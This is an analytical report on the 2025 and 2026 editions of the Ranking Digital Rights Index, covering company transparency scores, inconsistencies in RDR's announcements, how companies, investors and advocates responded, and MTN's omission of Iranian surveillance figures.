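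Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) stated in its announcement, *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025), that companies were training AI models on the data of billions of people "with no way for users to opt out". Ndiwalana's detailed finding in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* is weaker. Most companies did not disclose whether users had a choice. Amazon and Apple did let people control whether their data trained the algorithms behind Alexa and Siri. Alibaba's assistant, AliGenie, and TikTok allowed no opt-out, and TikTok was the only social media service to state clearly that it used people's data this way by default. For most of the others, users could not have learned from the published policies whether they could opt out, which in practice may be much the same as having no choice.

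The top scores for transparency about algorithms had risen. ByteDance scored 38% and Alibaba 36%, well above the best score of 2022, which was Yahoo's. The average was 21%, and Apple, Amazon, Samsung and Tencent each scored 8%. ByteDance also led on targeted advertising, with 49%. Eleven of the 14 companies published nothing about the ads they had removed, according to the executive summary by Ranking Digital Rights. Microsoft had set the example three years earlier with Bing, but had stopped updating its figures.

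The announcement also says, in what appears to be a mistake, that no company had scored above 50% "for the third time in a row". Twitter and Yahoo both passed 50% in 2022, Twitter had done so in 2020, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists it at 55% in 2019. The re-evaluation of old answers does not remove the conflict, because X scored 40% after losing 14.62 points, which puts its earlier score at about 55%. RDR may have mixed up two findings. Its executive summary says only that no company scored above 50% overall in 2025, and uses the words "third assessment in a row" for the results on targeted advertising, where they are correct. RDR has offered no explanation, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) repeats the sentence in a copy of the release dated that November. The error makes the result sound more routine than it was. At least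 one platform had scored above 50% in every edition from 2017 to 2022, so 2025 was a new low for the leaders.

The announcement and the detailed results also differ on how many companies' scores fell. The announcement reports two, but the detailed results show three (X, VK and Apple). Apple lost about a quarter of a point, so RDR may have treated its score as unchanged.

### The 2026 telecommunications edition

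RDR's latest results, published in June 2026, cover 12 telecommunications companies that it last ranked in 2022. Telefónica led for the fourth time in a row, with 57%. MTN of South Africa rose from sixth to second with 42%, and América Móvil of Mexico from seventh to third with 41%, according to Altiorem's summary, *Ranking digital rights*. This was the first time companies from outside Europe and the United States held two of the top three places. Ooredoo was last again, although its score rose from 9% to 14%. The average score rose from 29% to 34%.

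Eight of the companies scored between 36% and 42%, so a small change in score could move a company several places. Vodafone and AT&T each lost two points and dropped to fifth and sixth. Telefónica had a far larger lead, and its score stayed the same despite a slight decline in what it disclosed. Ranking Digital Rights explains in a footnote that it had reassessed some of Telefónica's older disclosures in the company's favour, which offset what the company had since stopped publishing. As with X, comparing the published totals of two editions gives a slightly inaccurate picture of the change.

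Most total scores rose, but in *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), Ranking Digital Rights judged the companies less transparent about network shutdowns and censorship demands than four years earlier. It did not put a figure on the decline. These disclosures matter because the companies can cut off a region's internet connection or block a website when a government tells them to. Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners counted a record 313 shutdowns in 2025.

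All 12 companies acknowledged that a government might order them to shut down a network, and two thirds described how they handle such an order. Only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor disclosed how many of these orders they had received, and only MTN promised to notify the people affected. The executive summary names three companies, AT&T, MTN and Telefónica, that published any figures on orders to block websites or accounts. Ndiwalana adds Telenor in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*. América Móvil had the best score for explaining its procedures for government demands, though it had become less clear about which authorities order shutdowns. It did not disclose how many censorship requests it received, and without that number people in Mexico can't see whether its procedures ever lead to a refusal.

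Vodafone and MTN have also given up outside scrutiny by leaving the Global Network Initiative, to which they belonged in 2022 along with Orange and Telenor. In the initiative, companies, campaigners, academics and investors discuss government demands, and independent assessors review how members respond. Members could share information there that they considered too dangerous to publish, so a ranking based on public documents does not fully reflect the loss.

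The telecommunications companies resemble the platforms on the newer subjects. Nearly all have published principles or commitments on AI, but none says whether customers can stop their data from being used to develop algorithms. All but Ooredoo offer some way to opt out of personalised ads. Only Telefónica says it assesses how targeted advertising may affect freedom of expression and privacy.

MTN ranks second despite a large gap in its reporting. It owns 49% of MTN Irancell, an operator in Iran, but leaves that company's figures on government surveillance demands out of its reports, arguing that a minority owner cannot influence management decisions. MTN's first transparency report included the figures, which showed that Iran was by far the largest source of demands for user data. The company later replaced that report with a version that omits them. The omission probably has little effect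 on MTN's ranking, because Iran is not its home market.

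## How companies, investors and advocates responded

Ten of the 14 platforms commented on their preliminary grades before RDR published the 2022 Scorecard. Google and the three Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent) did not. Abrougui and colleagues report that platforms increasingly give constructive feedback because they recognise that it can raise their scores.

Researchers at Ranking Digital Rights thought the Chinese companies had less reason to engage with human rights groups, but they could not explain Google's silence. By responding, Google could have provided newer versions of the outdated policies that lowered its score, if it had any, so its silence may have lost it points. But Baidu and Tencent each gained nearly three points without taking part.

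### Access Now's letters

After RDR publishes an index, Access Now writes to the ranked companies, asks each to make at least one improvement RDR has recommended, and invites a public reply.

| Index | Companies asked | Companies that replied |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24 | 10 by March 2020 |
| 2020 | 26 | 12 by 26 July 2021 |
| 2022, platforms only | 14 | 7 by 23 September 2022 |
| 2025, platforms only | 14 | 2 by 20 October 2025 |

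Access Now's *Checking up on Big Tech* (2021) lists the companies that replied about the 2020 index, only five of which were platforms. The number of platforms that replied later rose to seven, then fell to two. Google did not reply in 2021, 2022 or 2025.

Access Now sent the 2022 letters on 26 July. Yahoo, VK, Kakao, Meta and Microsoft had replied by early September (Oribhabor, 2022, *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies*), and Amazon replied soon after. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now & Ranking Digital Rights ask for improvements* (2022) records a second request to the remaining eight companies on 13 September, which only Samsung answered.

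Yahoo and Kakao were the most complimentary. Smith (2022), the head of Yahoo's human rights programme, wrote that the company was proud of its performance and studied RDR's results every year, but did not name any policy that Yahoo had changed as a result. Kakao (2022) credited the Scorecard with "a lot of insight" into how to improve its human rights policies, and mentioned its new Tech for Good Committee and its Human Rights and Tech Ethics Team. Kakao (2022) had announced the committee the day before Access Now's letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. The Scorecard, published three months earlier, might have contributed. Kakao had already set up a board committee on privacy and freedom of expression, which RDR attributes to criticism of a rogue chatbot.

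Access Now asked Microsoft to bring LinkedIn and Skype up to the standard of Bing, Outlook and OneDrive, particularly on third-party requests. Microsoft (2022) replied that Skype was already covered by the same services agreement and privacy statement as the other three, and that LinkedIn had its own policies because it is a professional network. The reply corrects the impression that Skype had weaker terms, but leaves open whether Microsoft disclosed as much about third-party requests for Skype as for Outlook, which is what Access Now wanted to know.

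Amazon (2022) linked to its privacy notice and Alexa's privacy settings, and described a human rights assessment of the raw materials in its devices, which has little to do with freedom of expression or privacy. It did not mention RDR or its own last place in the ranking. VK referred Access Now to its sustainability reporting for information on government requests. Access Now wanted Samsung to publish more about its privacy assessments and to carry out similar ones for freedom of expression, advertising and algorithms. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from Samsung* (2022) contains only a thank-you and a sentence saying that the company was in touch with RDR.

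Only Meta disputed the standards themselves. Access Now had asked it to be more open about government censorship demands, especially those affecting WhatsApp and Messenger. Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try* (2022) quotes and answers four objections from Meta's reply.

Meta wrote that at least some of RDR's goals should be attainable. RDR replied that all of them were, and pointed out that no company published figures on enforcing its own content rules in 2015, while by 2022 companies that didn't were becoming the exception. That is good evidence that goals for transparency reporting are attainable, but it is less convincing for a standard such as having targeted advertising off by default, which Meta could meet only by giving up a good deal of revenue.

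Meta also complained that it got no credit for publishing what its human rights assessments had found. RDR conceded that its indicators focus on how a company carries out an assessment, but added that Meta had published too little of its assessment of India and nothing comparable on advertising. Meta's argument seems stronger, because even an incomplete summary of the findings can tell people in India more about the risks they face than a description of the procedure.

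The disagreement over AI was about wording. Meta says in its policy that human rights "guide" its work on AI. RDR had given it partial credit for an implied commitment, but full credit required an explicit one. Meta could therefore have gained points by rewriting a sentence, without changing how it builds anything.

Meta questioned whether private messaging services should meet the same standards as social media. RDR answered that Messenger was not yet encrypted and that police had obtained Messenger chats that led to criminal charges in states where abortion was illegal. It added that even an encrypted service can report how many accounts it restricts. Meta would struggle to count messages it can't read, but it knows which accounts it has closed. Meta raised the issue of private messaging again in 2025, when Access Now (2025) asked it to let WhatsApp and Messenger users appeal against moderation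 decisions.

In its 2022 reply, Meta also promised to publish figures on posts that governments had reported for breaking Meta's own rules, and to tell users when it removed their posts for allegedly breaking the law. RDR had long asked for both, but did not claim that Meta was acting because of the index.

The next table lists what Access Now asked of the nine platforms that had not formally replied by July 2021, and what it asked of them four years later.

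| Company | Request in 2021 | Request in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Commit to freedom of expression and privacy as human rights | Disclose what user data it infers, shares and keeps |
| Apple | Explain how it enforces its own rules, including app removals | Publish policies on developing algorithms |
| Baidu | Report third-party demands for censorship and user data | Explain how its recommendations and ad targeting work |
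| Google (Alphabet) | Assess the human rights impact of its rule enforcement, ads and algorithms | The same |
| Meta (then Facebook) | Publish consistent figures on enforcing its rules, including those for ads | Improve appeals and privacy complaints |
| Samsung | Explain how it handles third-party requests | Assess the impact of its rule enforcement, ads and algorithms |
| Tencent | Publish how much content it restricts | Assess the impact of its rule enforcement, ads and algorithms |
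| VK (then Mail.Ru) | Publish figures on removed content and suspended accounts | Renew its commitment to freedom of expression and privacy |
| Yandex | Report in more detail on government and private requests | Report in detail on censorship demands and rule enforcement |

Two companies later did at least part of what Access Now had asked in 2021. Apple published more about how it enforces its App Store rules in time for the 2022 Scorecard, and by 2025 Alibaba had pledged to respect human rights. The letter to Alibaba was probably a minor influence at most, because the company also faced a Chinese crackdown and pressure from foreign investors. Access Now made new requests of some companies that had not met the old ones. Meta still published no figures on ad enforcement in September 2022, and Baidu still disclosed nothing about government demands in 2025. Access Now (2021) called its recommendation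 to Google "timely, and achievable", and repeated it almost unchanged four years later.

During the 2021 round, Verizon Media, now Yahoo, published an update on how it enforced its advertising policies. Access Now presented the update as part of the company's response, so this is one of the clearer cases of a letter leading to a disclosure.

Advocates have also used RDR's standards. In December 2021, a group of civil society organisations published a second edition of the Santa Clara Principles, which are guidelines on transparency in content moderation. RDR had argued that companies should be at least as open about moderating targeted ads as about moderating users' posts, and it announced that the new edition covers paid content.

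### Investors

In 2021, investors with nearly $6 trillion in assets signed a statement calling on the ranked companies to make specific improvements that RDR had identified. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a long-standing partner of RDR, had recruited them. By April 2022, new signatories had brought the total to $9 trillion. Signing a statement is easier than voting against a board, and the totals include all the signatories' assets. Their stakes in the ranked companies would be much smaller.

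RDR went further in 2022 by directly supporting shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta. It helped write the Alphabet proposal, which was for a human rights assessment of Federated Learning of Cohorts, Google's planned alternative to tracking people with cookies. The system would have grouped people by their browsing habits and let advertisers target the groups. Google promoted it as better for privacy, but RDR suspected its real purpose was to strengthen Google's control of online advertising. The Meta proposal was for an assessment of the company's targeted advertising, and was one of a dozen on the ballot at the end of May. In the same season, other shareholders cited RDR's standards in proposals at Apple and Twitter.

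In September, RDR wrote that Meta's shareholders were "vigorously supporting" calls to assess these harms but that Mark Zuckerberg's voting power had defeated them. It gave no figures for that claim, but *RDR Keeps Receipts* (2022) gave one for a separate proposal to abolish Meta's dual-class shares. Shareholders had tried to abolish them every year since 2014, and in 2021 their proposal would have won 90% of the vote without Zuckerberg's votes.

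When a founder controls most of a company's votes, the official result is a poor measure of what outside shareholders want. If a founder with 55% of the votes opposes a proposal that 90% of the remaining votes support, the official result is only about 40%, and the proposal fails. But the 90% at Meta doesn't measure outside shareholders' interest in human rights either, because they gain power if insiders lose their extra votes. Far fewer of them might support an assessment of the advertising that funds their dividends.

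RDR said shareholder proposals had led Microsoft to make new commitments on human rights assessments and transparency reporting, and had won substantial support at Apple. Not all such proposals relied on the index. Members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of shareholders and allied groups, had filed more than 400 on a wide range of subjects by February 2022. Shareholders were still asking Alphabet for an assessment of targeted advertising in 2025, which suggests that they had not obtained a satisfactory one.

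By supporting shareholder proposals, RDR became an advocate for the standards it grades companies against. It grades Alphabet and Meta on whether they assess the risks of targeted advertising, and it campaigned for their shareholders to demand those assessments. Outsiders can still check its grades.

### MTN and the missing Iranian figures

MTN did more than most companies to meet advocates' demands, but later withdrew some of what it had published. Its first transparency report covered 2019 and gave country-by-country figures on requests for user data. Andere attributes the report to "mounting pressure from civil society" in *MTN’s first transparency report marks a milestone, but raises questions*. RDR has dated the report both to 2020 and to the period just after the 2020 index, which came out in February 2021. The earlier date fits better because MTN released its second report in 2021.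 If that date is right, the 2020 index cannot have prompted the first report, though earlier editions may have helped.

Andere also found serious errors in it. For Nigeria, where the government had made more than 4,500 requests, MTN cited three bills that were not yet law. For Ghana, it cited a constitutional article on property rights and a 2010 law that seems to have no public record. Andere argued that if MTN had really used these texts to decide which requests were lawful, it had failed to protect its customers. RDR's indicators can show whether a company explains its legal basis for handing over data, but checking the explanation requires knowledge of local law.

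In September 2020, RDR, Access Now and other groups wrote to MTN's new chief executive (Access Now, *Open letter to MTN’s new Chief Executive Officer*). They asked the company to engage with RDR throughout its research and to join the Global Network Initiative as an observer. MTN had joined the initiative by 2022 but has since left. Few companies have credited the index as directly as MTN (2021) did in a letter of 21 July 2021. It thanked Access Now for recognising it as the most improved company in the 2020 index, and wrote that it took an active part in RDR's process and studied all the findings "with a view to continuously improve our practices and reporting".

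MTN was less responsive to Access Now's request for separate figures on orders to shut down networks. It pointed to its latest report, which grouped shutdowns with blocked phone numbers, SIM cards and other service restrictions. A total of 100 could therefore include a nationwide shutdown or consist entirely of cancelled SIM cards. Andere had criticised the first report for the same grouping. By the 2022 telecommunications edition, RDR was giving MTN credit for its figures on shutdowns, and the company's score had risen from 23% to 34%.

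MTN omitted the figures for Irancell, its joint venture in Iran, from the second report, citing "insufficient information and in-country reporting limitations". It then deleted the first report from its website without explanation. Taraaz, a human rights group, suspected that the Iranian government had pressured Irancell to hide evidence of surveillance. RDR and Taraaz publicly asked MTN to explain the limitations, but had received no reply by December 2021.

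By its third report, in 2022, MTN was instead arguing that it was only a minority owner of Irancell, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *MTN Group Limited*. But Irancell was already a joint venture when MTN first published the figures, so ownership does not explain why MTN later dropped them. Government pressure would explain it, though RDR offers no direct evidence of any.

RDR grades MTN mainly on its South African operations, so in autumn 2021 Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan organisation, adapted RDR's method to compare MTN's privacy policies across Africa. The group found stronger policies in South Africa and Nigeria than in Uganda.

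### Published policy and actual conduct

The main objection to the index is that it rewards companies for what they publish rather than how they behave. Some of the best evidence comes from RDR's own staff. In an essay RDR published in 2021, Jie Zhang reported that Baidu and Tencent had been more transparent about how they collect data than any other platform in the 2020 index. Both had promised to collect only the data a service needed, and Douyin had made a similar promise.

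Chinese regulators nevertheless rebuked all three companies over their apps in 2021. In May the internet regulator listed 105 apps, including Baidu's main app, that had illicitly collected data or failed to let people delete or correct it. It disciplined Douyin and Tencent's phone security app for collecting information irrelevant to their services. In August the industry ministry said that WeChat had illegally used people's contacts and locations. By the end of the year the ministry had publicly accused Tencent four times of collecting data illegally through its apps, and had ordered the company to submit every update for testing.

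The comparison isn't exact, because the rebukes came after RDR's cut-off date and covered many apps that RDR had not graded. The regulators were also part of a political campaign to bring the industry under control. Even so, repeated findings against several companies are hard to dismiss, and they concern the same practice that the policies ruled out.

Zhang also describes how Alibaba and Tencent let people turn off targeted ads but made the choice nearly useless by turning the ads back on after six months. Tencent removed the time limit on 29 October 2021, while facing a lawsuit over it, and Alibaba updated its shopping service Taobao on 1 November, the day China's new privacy law took effect. Legal pressure is much more likely than the index to have caused both changes. The same is true of the companies' detailed plans for data breaches, which Zhang links to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017.

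RDR argues that nobody can press a company to change without first understanding how it operates, and that companies reveal little unless pushed. Anyone can read a company's policies, whereas RDR's researchers can't inspect the servers of 14 platforms. Once a company has promised to collect only necessary data, journalists, investors and users can hold it to that promise. Abrougui and colleagues write that investors use RDR's standards to find cases where companies' "declarations deviate from their deeds".

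This is a reasonable defence of grading disclosure, and MTN's figures on Iran illustrate it well. Because the company had published them once, outsiders noticed when they disappeared and could ask why. The defence is weaker for data collection inside an app. Users who read Tencent's promise could not tell that the company was breaking it, and it took regulators with legal powers to act.
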